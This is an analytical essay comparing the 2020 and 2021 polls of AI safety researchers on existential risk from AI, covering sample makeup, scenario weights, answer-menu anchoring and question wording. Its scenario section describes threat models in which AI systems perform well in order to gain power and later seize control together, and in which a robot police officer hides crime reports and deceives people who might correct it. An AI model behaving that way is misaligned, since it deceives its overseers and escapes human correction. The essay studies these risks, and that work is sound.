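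The missing employer labels could also change the table's order. One respondent who gave no employer answered 92% to both questions. If that person was at OpenAI, OpenAI's mean on Question 2 would rise from 21% to 31%, above FHI's. If the person at OpenAI was instead the unlabelled respondent who answered 3% to both, the mean would fall to 18%.

Readers can't work out OpenAI's response rate either. Bensinger published the number of recipients at MIRI but not at the other organisations, and the figure for OpenAI was partly a guess. Six replies would be a high response rate if ten people were suitable, but if 40 were, the lab's row would reflect the views of those who felt like answering.

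### What people expected beforehand

In September 2017, after conversations with researchers inside and outside MIRI, Bensinger predicted that at least four in five safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and MIRI would see a greater than 10% chance that the research community would fail to solve one or more technical AI safety problems, and that the future would be permanently and drastically worse as a result. That outcome is close to the one described in Question 1.

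Bensinger repeated the prediction in the 2021 forum argument that led to the poll, and others there doubted it. Joe Carlsmith, whose analysis of AI risk had started the argument, said the claim was in some tension with what he knew of researchers' views outside MIRI. Another participant offered Bensinger a bet and added that the claim had probably been false in 2017 too.

To check his original claim, Bensinger looked at the 19 people who had named one of the five organisations and ticked at least one of the research boxes. Of these, 11 (58%) had given an answer above 10% on Question 1. Among those who had ticked the technical box, it was 10 out of 15 (67%). He called this "a far cry" from what he had predicted. He thought opinion in the field had probably shifted since 2017, but he also took the result as evidence against his claim and said he should have hedged more when repeating it.

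| Declared affiliation | Researchers counted | Above 10% on Question 1 | At least 10% on Question 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| FHI | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepMind | 0 | – | – |
| Total | 19 | 11 (58%) | 16 (84%) |

The last column shows how much the result depends on the word "more". Five of the eight people who counted against Bensinger had answered exactly 10%. If he had predicted that 80% of researchers would say *at least* 10%, he would have been right. This is a weak defence of the prediction as he wrote it. But people who answer 10% are mostly choosing a round number, so a threshold at the most popular answer is a poor test, and "far cry" is too harsh a verdict given these numbers.

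MIRI's five researchers still account for a good part of the total. Of the other 14, 6 (43%) gave more than 10%. Before he knew his colleagues' current numbers, Bensinger had also written that he would be very surprised if most people fell between 1% and 10%, even with MIRI excluded, but eight of these 14 did.

Forum readers mostly made the opposite mistake. One reader guessed the mean for every organisation before seeing the results, and posted the guesses below *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*:

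| Organisation | Question 1 guess (%) | Question 1 result (%) | Question 2 guess (%) | Question 2 result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | 13 | 15 | 21 |
| FHI | 7 | 19 | 11 | 27 |
| DeepMind | 6 | – | 8 | – |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 15 | 39 | 18 | 39 |
| Open Philanthropy | 6 | 16 | 8 | 35 |
| MIRI | 50 | 70 | 60 | 80 |

All ten of the reader's guesses that can be checked were too low. The reader thought their own relative optimism had influenced their guesses about everyone else. They correctly guessed that MIRI's staff would be the most worried and CHAI's the second most. They expected OpenAI's staff to be more worried than those at FHI and Open Philanthropy, and DeepMind's to tie with Open Philanthropy's as the least worried. So this reader was not assuming that people at labs play down the danger.

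The guess for OpenAI was also the closest, off by two points on Question 1 and six on Question 2. The guess for Open Philanthropy on Question 2 was the furthest off, by 27 points. That result may have been hard to foresee for someone who thought the two questions were nearly the same.

Michael, the reader whose answer to Question 1 changed when he read the notes, made separate predictions for MIRI and everyone else. For Question 1 he expected a mean of 40% at MIRI, and a mean of 7% and a median of 5% elsewhere. The actual mean was 70% at MIRI, and the others had a mean of about 19% and a median of 12.5%. (Bensinger gave that median as 10% in his reply, but the two middle answers of the 22 are 10% and 15%.) Michael also expected about a quarter of the respondents to come from MIRI, but it supplied 19% of those who named an employer and 11% of the total. For the poll as a whole he predicted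 a mean of 14%, less than half the actual figure.

Of the five readers who predicted the overall mean for Question 1, four guessed too low, from 14% to 23%, and the fifth guessed 69%. The closest pair of guesses for the two questions was 23% and 33%, compared with results of about 30% and 40%.

People who followed the field closely may have guessed so low because researchers were more worried in private than they sounded in public, or because the poll drew replies from the more worried among them. The guesses can't separate the two explanations, since both would produce answers higher than an outside observer expected. Sam Clarke's guess is the most informative. He had helped run the 2020 poll and had seen its results, not yet published, from 75 people who worked on AI safety and governance, many of them at the same organisations. Those results led him to predict a median of 5% on both questions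 of Bensinger's 2021 poll, where the actual medians were 20% and 30%.

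## The August 2020 poll on how an AI catastrophe would happen

In August 2020, nine months before Bensinger's poll, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked a similar group of researchers what sort of AI disaster they expected, which Bensinger's respondents did not have to say. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the original scenarios, but critics had since attacked them and other writers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts. By 2020 it was unclear which scenarios the people working on the problem found most plausible. Clarke and colleagues wanted to find out, partly to help researchers decide which scenarios deserved more study.

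They invited 135 people and 75 replied (56%). The invitations went to FHI, CHAI, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, which all received Bensinger's poll too, and to eight other organisations:

- the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University
- Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal
- the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing extreme suffering in the future
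- the Future of Life Institute
- the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute
- AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop
- the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies

Some independent researchers also received the poll. OpenAI and DeepMind were not on the list of recipients. The most similar organization on the list was the Partnership on AI, but its staff don't build AI systems.

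Before sending out the questions, the team tested them in about ten calls, in which a tester filled in the survey while thinking aloud. The best testers were people eligible for the survey itself, and there were so few of them that the team had to limit the calls. Clarke later described the process, including what went wrong, in *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*. Nobody on the team had experience with surveys, and he concluded that anyone planning a large one should seriously consider recruiting someone with that experience.

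### What counted as "due to AI"

Clarke and colleagues used Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe and called one "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included catastrophes that AI causes directly, those that would not have happened without AI, and futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

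This definition can include catastrophes in which AI played no part. In the comments below Clarke and colleagues' results, a reader imagined that nobody has built AGI by 2050 and that a nuclear war that year ruins civilisation for good. If an aligned AGI would have prevented the war, the war counts as due to AI, because humanity could have avoided it by developing AI differently.

The authors replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions. Schuett guessed that the point hadn't occurred to most respondents and probably hadn't distorted the results much. But one respondent, Daniel Filan, remembered being unsure whether to count these catastrophes, and Schuett accepted that this was some evidence against his guess.

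Another commenter objected that the definition of catastrophe combined the harm from too much AI with the harm from too little. A 10% chance of catastrophe on this definition could be a reason to stop AI research or to fund more of it. The pollsters replied that they had asked what might go wrong, not what to do about it. That's a reasonable defence of the scenario questions, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the overall probability.

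The broad definition also causes a problem in the scenario questions. The war option, described below, only covers wars that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI. The 2050 war doesn't meet that condition, so it fits only under "other". Respondents gave "other" more weight than any named scenario, and some of that weight may have come from people thinking about the harm of not having AI, though the published figures don't show how much.

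### The six options

Respondents assigned weights to five named scenarios and to "other". Clarke and colleagues chose the five scenarios that had featured most in earlier discussions. Each came with a short description and a reference to a longer text.

**Superintelligence.** A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future ends up containing very little that people value. This scenario depends on speed. Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why AI might quickly go from human level to far beyond it. AI systems that are slightly better than people could speed up AI research, or a modest increase in spending could produce an enormous increase in ability. Either way, the leading system would have technology that nobody else could match, and its builders would have had no chance to see what its goals lead to at that level of ability.

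The scenario took its name from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Clarke and colleagues later thought this was probably a mistake, because the book describes many other scenarios.

**Influence-seeking systems.** This scenario comes from Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Training selects AI systems that appear to do well at a task. A system that wants power for its own sake also has a reason to do well, because this keeps it running and gives it control of resources. Its builders therefore can't use good performance to tell it apart from a system that wants what they want. Companies and governments put many such systems to work, and the systems benefit from cooperating while the world is stable. Then something unusual happens, perhaps an event that weakens human control, and many of the systems start pursuing their real goals at once. Humans die out or permanently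 lose all influence over the future. This can happen without any single system being far ahead of the others.

The **easily measured goals** scenario also comes from Christiano's essay. Votes, profits and reported crimes are easy to count, but it is hard to measure how good a politician is, how much a company contributes or how safe a city is. People already use these numbers as stand-ins for those qualities, and this works passably. But it is much easier to train an AI system to improve the number than to improve what it stands for. Astral Codex Ten's example is a robot police officer, ordered to cut the crime rate, that makes crimes as hard as possible to report and then deceives anyone who might close the loophole. As such systems take over more of society, the figures keep improving while the things people cared about get worse, and people gradually lose the ability to notice or correct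 this.

Clarke and colleagues described the outcome as permanently losing "some" influence over the future, whereas the influence-seeking scenario ends in losing all of it. Losing some influence is not necessarily an existential catastrophe, so respondents had to consider only the worst versions. They also had to exclude cases where one of the other two AI takeovers happened too.

Christiano was working at OpenAI when he wrote the essay that supplied two of the five scenarios. Nobody asked his colleagues there how likely they thought those two scenarios were.

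In the **war** scenario, AI makes war more likely or more destructive. The catastrophe had to result from deliberate human actions and depend on developments in AI. The reference for this scenario was Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance. One route is a race in which a country that gains a decisive military advantage from AI uses it before others catch up, or its rivals see this coming and attack first. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (Clarke, 2022) gives the example of AI that finds hidden launch sites. A country whose missiles could no longer survive a first strike would have a reason to fire them early.

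In the misuse scenario, someone deliberately uses AI to do something that ends in catastrophe. The poll cited a 2016 text by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen, a dictatorship could use it to predict and crush dissent forever, or a few billionaires could use it to become a permanent ruling class. Respondents had to exclude misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI.

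**Other.** Respondents could describe what they had in mind, and most of their scenarios had no public write-up. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* draws on transcripts of all these comments (it misdates the survey to 2019). Respondents wrote about critical infrastructure that becomes fragile once AI systems run it, automated systems that fail when they interact, and a slow erosion of values, institutions and human abilities. Some worried about bureaucracies of AI systems that nobody oversees. Others described a world that is too stable, in which AI locks in a poor arrangement.

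Clarke's later classification includes two futures of this last kind. In "value erosion", competition leaves humanity powerless without any AI system seizing control. In a "lame" future, people make permanent but mediocre choices about values or government. He put both under AI-enabled dystopia, along with totalitarianism, which a respondent to the 2020 poll would probably have counted as misuse.

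### One invented answer

Suppose a respondent imagines 100 histories that all end in an existential catastrophe due to AI, and sorts them.

She first decides that AI systems take control of the future against people's wishes in 45 of the histories. She gives only 5 of these to superintelligence, because she doubts that one system could race ahead of all the rest, 25 to influence-seeking systems and 15 to easily measured goals. Of the remaining 55 histories, she thinks 20 are wars and 10 are misuse. She puts the other 25 under "other". In these, nobody fights or plans any harm, but society becomes so dependent on systems it doesn't understand that it can't recover when they fail.

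| Scenario | Weight (%) |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 5 |
| Influence-seeking systems | 25 |
| Easily measured goals | 15 |
| War | 20 |
| Misuse | 10 |
| Other | 25 |
| Total | 100 |

Sorting is harder than this table suggests. In one of her histories, a government starts a war over AI, wins, and then uses AI surveillance to rule the world permanently. Under the rules this counts as war, although the lasting harm comes from the surveillance. In another, the war would have happened anyway, so the same surveillance state would count as misuse. In a third, a company pursues an easily measured profit target, and its systems eventually take control in a crisis. This counts as influence-seeking, although the easily measured goal caused the problem.

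She also had to leave out any scenario she had thought about for less than an hour. If she had thought about misuse for less than an hour, her answers would add up to 90%.

Several respondents also told the authors that the scenarios weren't mutually exclusive. The authors already knew about the overlaps. During the test calls, one tester had persuaded them to change how they handled these, and the next had suggested changing it back.

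The published means show some sign of this. They were between 15% and 18% for the five named scenarios and 25% for "other". If the lowest of the five was 15% and the highest 18%, the six means add up to between 103% and 112%. They would add up to 100% if every respondent had divided exactly 100% among the six options. Rounding could explain a small excess, and blank answers and overlapping scenarios could explain a larger one.

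### What came back

The median weight was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other". From the medians alone, a reader might conclude that researchers had no idea which scenario was most likely and weighted them about evenly.

Most respondents favored some scenarios heavily over others. In total, 64% gave at least three scenarios 10% or less each, which left at least 70% for the rest, and 51% gave at least two scenarios 5% or less each. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Because each person's answers had to total 100%, these were different people, each fairly confident in a different scenario.

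For example, if five researchers each gave 40% to a different named scenario, 10% to each of the other four and 20% to "other", the median for every named scenario would be 10%.

| Researcher | Superintelligence | Influence-seeking | Easily measured goals | War | Misuse | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
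| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Mean | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 20 |

These medians and means are close to the real ones, even though each of the five people thinks a different scenario is most likely. The median for each scenario doesn't reflect how high its top estimate is, because only one person in five favours that scenario.

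Clarke and colleagues measured disagreement by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between people's answers and the mean answer. For researcher A's favourite in the table, one answer is 24 points from the mean and four are 6 points from it, which averages 9.6. In the real poll, the deviation was between 9 and 18 points depending on the scenario, and 13 for superintelligence. For comparison, Clarke and colleagues noted that it would be about 28 if respondents had split into six equal groups, each giving 100% to a different option. The real answers were therefore between a third and two thirds of the way from complete agreement to complete polarisation, which is a lot of disagreement among people who read the same blog posts and go to the same conferences.

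The middle half of the answers also covered a wide range. For superintelligence, a quarter of respondents gave 5% or less and a quarter gave 20% or more, a gap of 15 percentage points. For other options, the gap was as large as 31 points.

Clarke and colleagues also published the combined weight for the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take control of the future (superintelligence, influence-seeking systems and easily measured goals). The median was 50%, although the three separate medians add up to at most 37.5%. The median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. In the invented table, the combined weights are 60% for A, B and C and 30% for D and E, so their median is 60%, twice the sum of the separate medians.

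Martin makes this kind of mistake when he adds the medians for war, misuse and "other" and concludes that these options cover around 40% of the probability. If each respondent's six answers add up to 100%, a median of 50% for the three misalignment scenarios combined implies a median of 50% for the other three combined. By that measure, the typical respondent thought an AI catastrophe was as likely to come from something else as from a takeover by misaligned AI. This is probably the poll's most useful result, because most discussion in the field was about takeovers.

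### How sure were they?

Respondents also rated how certain they were of their answers, on a scale from 0 (choosing answers at random) to 6 (the certainty people have about a fair die). The median was 2.

Respondents gave sharply different answers, and few trusted their own. These results are compatible, since someone can find war by far the most plausible scenario and still admit that an afternoon's argument might change their mind. But the low confidence does mean that the disagreement is partly noise, because some respondents would have answered differently a month later. Clarke and colleagues didn't ask anyone twice, so there is no way to tell how much of the disagreement is noise.

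Clarke later worried most about failures that the survey team couldn't see. For example, two respondents might interpret "superintelligence" differently, and the averages wouldn't show it. He didn't think sharper wording would have solved this, because many of the concepts have no definition that most of the field would accept. He would have included more open questions and seriously considered interviews, in which a researcher can check what the other person means. He thought interviews might even have taken less time because the population was so small.

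The team had planned to study which arguments motivate people to work on AI safety and governance. It could draw no clear conclusions because some respondents rejected or didn't follow its distinction between "general" and "specific" arguments.

The poll also wasn't preregistered, meaning there was no public commitment to hypotheses and methods before the data came in. Clarke wrote that he had mostly relied on staring at the results until something interesting emerged. Writing up the conclusions took two laborious rounds, and reviewers found flaws in the first. The lack of preregistration matters little for the medians, which only describe the answers, but it gives more reason to doubt claims about patterns, such as who favoured which scenario.

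In 2023 a forum reader, Maxime Riche, tried to use the weightings to set priorities among fields of work. He matched each scenario to a field that might prevent it, and calculated that improving cooperation was half as important as the hard version of the alignment problem. Clarke advised against this because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and better cooperation would probably reduce the risk of misalignment as well as war. Riche replied that uncertainty was a reason to spread effort over several fields, and that he knew of no more reliable estimates. He has a point about spreading effort, but that conclusion doesn't depend on his calculation.

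### The decline of the superintelligence scenario

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues were careful not to treat this as evidence against Bostrom's scenario, because a respondent could have kept the same view of how fast AI could improve but come to think that another disaster would happen first.

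The authors say people had begun paying attention to almost all the alternatives only in the previous four years or so. Somebody who started in 2014 had one well-developed scenario to think about, and by 2020 they had five, plus a box for others. The share going to the original scenario was therefore bound to fall for most people. Respondents also had to recall their earlier opinions, so the 69% is only a rough figure.

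Even so, the superintelligence scenario came out level with the others, though far more had been written about it. Clarke and colleagues concluded that researchers should work out the neglected scenarios in more detail. They admitted that earlier attempts to settle these disagreements had made little progress, but thought little effort had gone into them.

Some of that work has since appeared. In his report, for example, Martin works through example stories of war, totalitarianism and social decay and rates each for likelihood and severity. *Solving the Right Problem*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, is a systematic review of the ways writers have thought AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Its organisers say the field still lacks a consolidated overview, and they are asking experts to send in accounts they have missed.

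### The overall probabilities

Clarke and his co-authors also asked for catastrophe estimates, although they left them out of the shortened results. Respondents chose from a fixed list of percentages. Clarke gave these figures separately:

| Existential catastrophe due to AI | Mean (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 23 | 10 |
| Within the next 50 years | 12 | 5 |
| At any time, with no further work by people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality | 32 | 25 |

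Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Much of the early concern about AI risk arose in two overlapping communities, effective altruism and rationality.

The mean estimate for a catastrophe at any time is more than twice the median, so a minority with high estimates must be pulling up the mean. The mean for the next 50 years is about half the mean for all time, so on average respondents placed nearly half of the risk after 2070.

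In the last row, respondents were estimating the value of their own community's work. On average, they put the risk at 32% without that work and 23% with it, a reduction of nine percentage points, or a little over a quarter. The medians, 25% and 10%, suggest a larger effect, but the difference between two medians isn't the effect that a typical respondent expects. Respondents had chosen this work as a career, which gave them strong reason to believe it helps. Astral Codex Ten describes the row as the risk without a directed effort to prevent catastrophe. That is too strong, because the question excluded only the work of people in these movements.

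In the same post, Scott Alexander made another claim that the figures don't support, that even people in the field mostly put the chance of human extinction from unaligned AI at around 10%. The 10% covers every existential catastrophe due to AI, including wars between people, misuse, and futures in which humanity survives but falls short of its potential. Someone who gave the median estimate of 10% and put the median weight of 50% on the three misalignment scenarios would give those scenarios a 5% chance, and not all of that would be extinction.

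### A breakdown by field but not by employer

Alexander had read the full paper, and he is the main public source on how the answers varied between groups. He reported that people tended to worry slightly more about scenarios close to their own work. Those in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while those in technical work worried more about failures to solve hard optimisation problems, which roughly means the misalignment scenarios. He had to estimate the gap from graphs, and guessed it was something like 15% against 10%.

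He called this a fairly big difference in relative terms, though a small one in absolute terms. It may be due to chance. If the 75 respondents were split evenly between policy and technical work, and their answers were as spread out as those for superintelligence, a five-point gap between the two averages would appear by chance in nearly one poll in five. This is only a rough check, since the real split is unknown. The gap apparently pointed the expected way for several scenarios, which is some evidence that it is real, but the answers for all the scenarios add up to one total, so each additional scenario adds less evidence than it seems to.

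The correlations also suggest a weak effect. If policy researchers had given much more weight to both war and misuse, respondents who gave one a high weight would tend to do the same for the other. When Bensinger asked whether any scenarios went together, Clarke replied that he had found only weak correlations between some of them. He added that the correlations might have been stronger if respondents hadn't been told to skip scenarios they had barely considered.

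Alexander was more surprised by how little the scenarios differed overall. He had expected war and misuse to be rated much more likely than superintelligence. He reasoned that even if the stranger scenarios were correct, people could destroy themselves with ordinary malice and AI tools before those scenarios had time to begin.

An employer breakdown would have needed the raw data, which Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had promised respondents they would not share with anyone else. They regretted this promise when they wanted help with the analysis. Agreeing which summary statistics they could publish also took a while, because the wording had to satisfy everyone who took part. Forty-three of the 75 respondents named an employer, so the three could have compared at least the larger organisations. But the list had 12 organisations, so most groups would have been tiny.

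The authors don't seem to have published the full version. In June 2021 they wrote that they might publish it later and would share it on request with people who explained why they wanted it. Alexander described it that summer as not currently public. Clarke answered Riche's questions about the results in 2023 without referring him to a longer paper, and the summary still includes the offer to send one.

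The unpublished version of the 2020 survey would not settle how lab staff think about these scenarios, because the survey never went to OpenAI or DeepMind. Bensinger's 2021 poll did reach OpenAI, but he did not ask about wars, misuse or superintelligence. Both polls were anonymous, so nobody can match the six people who named OpenAI in 2021 to any view about how the catastrophe would happen. At most, the 2020 data could be used to compare policy researchers with technical researchers at universities and nonprofits, and that would require the unpublished version.

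## Why the two polls gave different overall estimates

In 2020 Clarke and his co-authors asked about every way that AI could ruin the future, including wars, deliberate misuse and disasters that better decisions about AI would have prevented. Bensinger's Question 2, in 2021, covered only losses from AI systems that don't do what their deployers intended. The 2020 estimates were much lower, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%, compared with 30% and 40% for Question 2, although they should have been higher because the 2020 question included everything in Question 2.

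On a like-for-like basis the gap is wider still. Counting only takeovers by misaligned AI systems, the typical 2020 estimate is around 5%, and that is the figure to set against Bensinger's 30%. (It is rough, because it multiplies two medians.)

In the discussion below Bensinger's results, three people tried to explain the gap. Clarke, writing a few days before his own results came out, thought several causes had combined. Bensinger pointed to the people each poll had reached and to the way respondents in 2020 had to enter their answers. Michael Aird, the reader whose forecasts for Bensinger's poll were too low, keeps a database of published estimates of existential risk. He considered the possible causes, found none big enough to explain the difference, and said he was still confused.

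### The mix of employers

Clarke's most concrete suggestion was that the polls differed in their share of MIRI staff. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in 2021 worked at MIRI (19%), compared with one of 43 in 2020 (2%). MIRI's staff gave by far the highest answers in 2021, so a poll with more of them will have a higher mean.

To see how much higher, keep the 2021 answers and change only MIRI's share. The mean for Question 2 was 80% at MIRI and 27.8% among people who named another employer:

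At MIRI's 2021 share: (5/27 × 80) + (22/27 × 27.8) ≈ 37.5

At MIRI's 2020 share: (1/43 × 80) + (42/43 × 27.8) ≈ 29

Reweighting lowers the 2021 estimate from 37.5% to 29%, which removes more than half of the gap with the 2020 estimate of 23%.

That comparison overstates how much the mix of employers explains, because the 23% is the mean for all respondents, including the 32 people in 2020 who named no employer. People who named no employer in 2021 had a mean of 44.6%. Giving that group its 2020 share of the total (32 of 75) and using the reweighted 29% for everyone else lowers the 2021 mean from 40% to about 36%, only about a quarter of the way to 23%. Some people who named no employer, in either year, may have worked at MIRI, so the true effect could be somewhat larger.

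Without the five MIRI answers, the median of the declared answers drops only from 30% to 26%. Those five were the highest on the list, so removing them shifts the middle by two or three places, and the answers around the middle are 22% and 30%.

| Whose answers | People | Mean (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, everyone who gave a number | 43 | 40 | 30 |
| 2021, named an employer | 27 | 37 | 30 |
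| 2021, named an employer other than MIRI | 22 | 28 | 26 |
| 2021, FHI, CHAI or Open Philanthropy | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 2021, governance researchers only | 10 | 32 | 16.5 |
| 2020, everyone | 75 | 23 | 10 |

The 2021 rows are answers to Question 2. OpenAI's absence from the 2020 poll makes the difference between the polls slightly harder to explain, because its staff gave relatively low answers in 2021. The fourth row, which excludes them, has a higher mean than the third.

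That leaves the eight organisations that only Clarke's team invited, which Bensinger thought might matter more than MIRI. He pointed out that the 2020 list had fewer AI researchers, more small groups and more groups whose main concern wasn't advanced AI. If, for illustration, half of the 2020 respondents came from these eight organisations and the other half answered like the 16 people in the fourth row, the first half would need a mean of about 16% to bring the overall mean down to 23%, which is believable. But about three quarters of them would have to answer 10% or less to bring the overall median down to 10%, and only a quarter of the 16 did.

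### Who counted as eligible

The two polls also had different entry rules: Bensinger's was based on whether people researched long-term AI topics, while Clarke's team wanted people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. Bensinger guessed that his rule would include more alignment researchers who had never thought much about forecasting, while Clarke's would include people who had spent a day working out a careful estimate but mainly worked on something else, such as biosecurity.

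A commenter who had answered the 2020 poll added that people with less expertise tend to defer to what they take to be expert opinion. If experts sound calmer in public than they are, such people will give low estimates.

Differences in the type of researcher polled can probably explain only part of the gap between the two polls. In 2021, governance researchers gave lower answers than the other respondents, but their answers alone were still above the 2020 figures on both measures, though only slightly on the median.

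### The answer menu

Respondents in 2020 chose from a list of 33 percentages that began at 0.0001%. Fourteen were below 10%, and only two (95% and 100%) were above 90%. The middle option was 20%. In Bensinger's 2021 poll, respondents could type any probability into a blank box.

He objected that so many closely spaced options at the bottom of the list suggested to respondents that low answers were normal. This would be anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards numbers they have just seen. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely but serious, and has never put a figure on it, can find 10% rather high on the 2020 list because it comes after fourteen smaller options, whereas 10% is about the lowest round number that comes to mind when filling in an empty box.

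Bensinger leaned towards thinking that the order of the list had made little difference, even though the low options came first and he had to scroll down three pages on his screen to see anything as high as 65%.

Anchoring can have an enormous effect on answers to questions like these. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a long forecasting tournament on existential risks, also surveyed the public. The median estimate was either 5% or 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference, depending on how the institute asked the question. The version that produced the low figure asked for odds and gave many very improbable events as examples. One reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* blamed the examples, while another expected odds to have this effect even with almost no examples, because people mostly see odds for very unlikely events such as winning the lottery.

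One reader pointed out that people who see percentages anchor on the range from 1 to 99, which is a problem for Bensinger's format too. Nobody in the 2021 poll answered below 1%, so Bensinger's empty box may be no more neutral than a list. Clarke's team had chosen a list on advice, because people reason badly about very small probabilities when they have to supply the number themselves.

An employee of the institute, speaking personally in the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought anchoring would affect researchers less than the public. The employee argued that most of the tournament's experts already had considered views on the topics, which left less room for the format to change their answers. That argument applies with some force to the 2020 poll, given its entry rule. The poll's respondents also used most of the answer options, judging by the range of estimates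 that Astral Codex Ten gives.

Having to choose from the 2020 list did not in itself lower the estimates. Nine of the 43 answers to Question 2 in 2021 weren't on that list, but moving each one to the nearest option changes the mean by less than a tenth of a point and leaves the median at 30%. Any effect must have come from the list changing respondents' sense of what a normal answer was. To account for the whole gap in the medians, it would have had to make the typical respondent cut an estimate by two thirds. That is tiny compared with the effect on the public, but it would be a large change for people who think about AI risk for a living, many of whom would have already had a number in mind.

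### The wording of the questions

Clarke thought "existential catastrophe" and Bensinger's "drastically less" meant nearly the same thing, but that the second sounded more likely. He also suspected that some of his respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction", despite the definition, because people often skip clarifications. Both effects would make the 2020 answers lower than the 2021 ones.

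The gap between a respondent's estimates for a drastic loss and for a catastrophe depends on how likely they think a pleasant but permanently mediocre future is, because such a future could count as a drastic loss but not as a catastrophe. The commenter who had answered the 2020 poll thought comparisons with the best possible future call for especially high estimates, because humanity is unlikely to arrange things perfectly. Bensinger replied that he had deliberately avoided such wording.

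AI Impacts, a different group, ran an experiment on wording in its 2023 survey of machine learning researchers. It randomly assigned each person one of three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The medians were 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The version that blamed human inability to control advanced AI got 10%, and a broader version that named no cause got 5%. The two polls show the same reversal, with the narrower question getting the higher answer, probably because naming a cause makes an outcome easier to picture.

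Unlike the 2020 question, Question 2 named a cause, so this effect probably explains part of the gap. A doubling would raise an estimate from 5% to 10%, or from 10% to 20%, but not to 30%.

### Who ran the poll and who replied

Bensinger warned that his job at MIRI and the forum argument could have influenced the answers. Some respondents gave their names, which he removed before publishing the results, so at least those people knew that he would see their answers.

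Clarke and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that the 2020 poll grew partly out of a fellowship at FHI. In 2021, the median answer to Question 2 was 15% at FHI and 70% at MIRI, so each poll's result differed from the other's in the direction of the views around its organisers. With only two polls, this may be coincidence.

A survey's organiser and framing can also affect who replies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that one researcher invited to AI Impacts' survey declined because of its framing. Another, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, answered but later regretted it because he thought the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. If such sceptics ignored Bensinger's email, the estimates from those who replied would be too high.

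The length of a poll could have a similar effect. Bensinger thought his two questions might have attracted people who were busier, lazier or less interested than those who took Clarke's much longer survey. It isn't obvious whether this would raise or lower the estimates. The longer poll still had the higher response rate, 56% against 38%. Length also doesn't necessarily make people quit partway through. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last one.

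Sceptics who didn't answer Bensinger's poll could explain a lot of the gap, but probably not all of it. Matching the 2020 response rate would have given him about 21 more replies, and even if all of them had been 10% or less, the median for Question 2 would have been 15%. The 2020 median isn't a fully reliable benchmark either, because 60 people didn't answer that poll.

Chance is a weaker explanation. Only nine of the 43 numerical answers to Question 2 were 10% or lower, compared with about half of the 2020 answers. If both polls had sampled randomly from the same pool of opinions, a difference that large would occur well under 1% of the time.

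### Which poll is the odd one out?

Another explanation is that people are reluctant to give high numbers. The commenter who had taken the 2020 poll remembered feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things he thought respectable effective altruists would put at 10%, though he gave his real figures anyway. Bensinger thought this kind of pressure was common, because calling a risk likely makes someone sound like a crank rather than a sober scientist describing a small risk that deserves attention. People might also fear starting a panic, or being accused of it.

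Aird saw a problem with this explanation. Reluctance should make the estimates people publish under their own names lower than their anonymous ones, but he knew of three earlier anonymous surveys, including the 2020 poll, and all had produced notably lower figures than Bensinger's. Reluctance could explain why forum readers, who had mostly seen public estimates, guessed too low, but not why two polls that both kept names out of the published results differed. If anything, respondents in 2020 had less reason to hold back, because Clarke's team had promised that only its three members would see the raw answers.

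Aird therefore thought something about the 2021 poll was unusual. It ranked about fourth highest among some 15 estimates he compared it with, although most of the others came from people at the same organisations. Several of the others covered only the next century or one kind of disaster, which would make them lower. He suspected that Bensinger's poll had either attracted more worried people or made people readier to give high numbers, though he wouldn't have predicted such a large effect from Bensinger's job or the forum argument. Beforehand, he had written in the comments on *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* that the poll would probably overweight MIRI, whose views he would give less than a third as much weight as those of all the other invited groups combined.

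Bensinger's criticism of the menu implies the opposite, that the 2020 figures were too low. The evidence doesn't settle which view is right. One of Aird's other anonymous surveys dated from 2008, and another had asked machine learning researchers. The commenter who had taken the 2020 poll objected that neither was a fair comparison. Without them, only the 2020 and 2021 polls remain.

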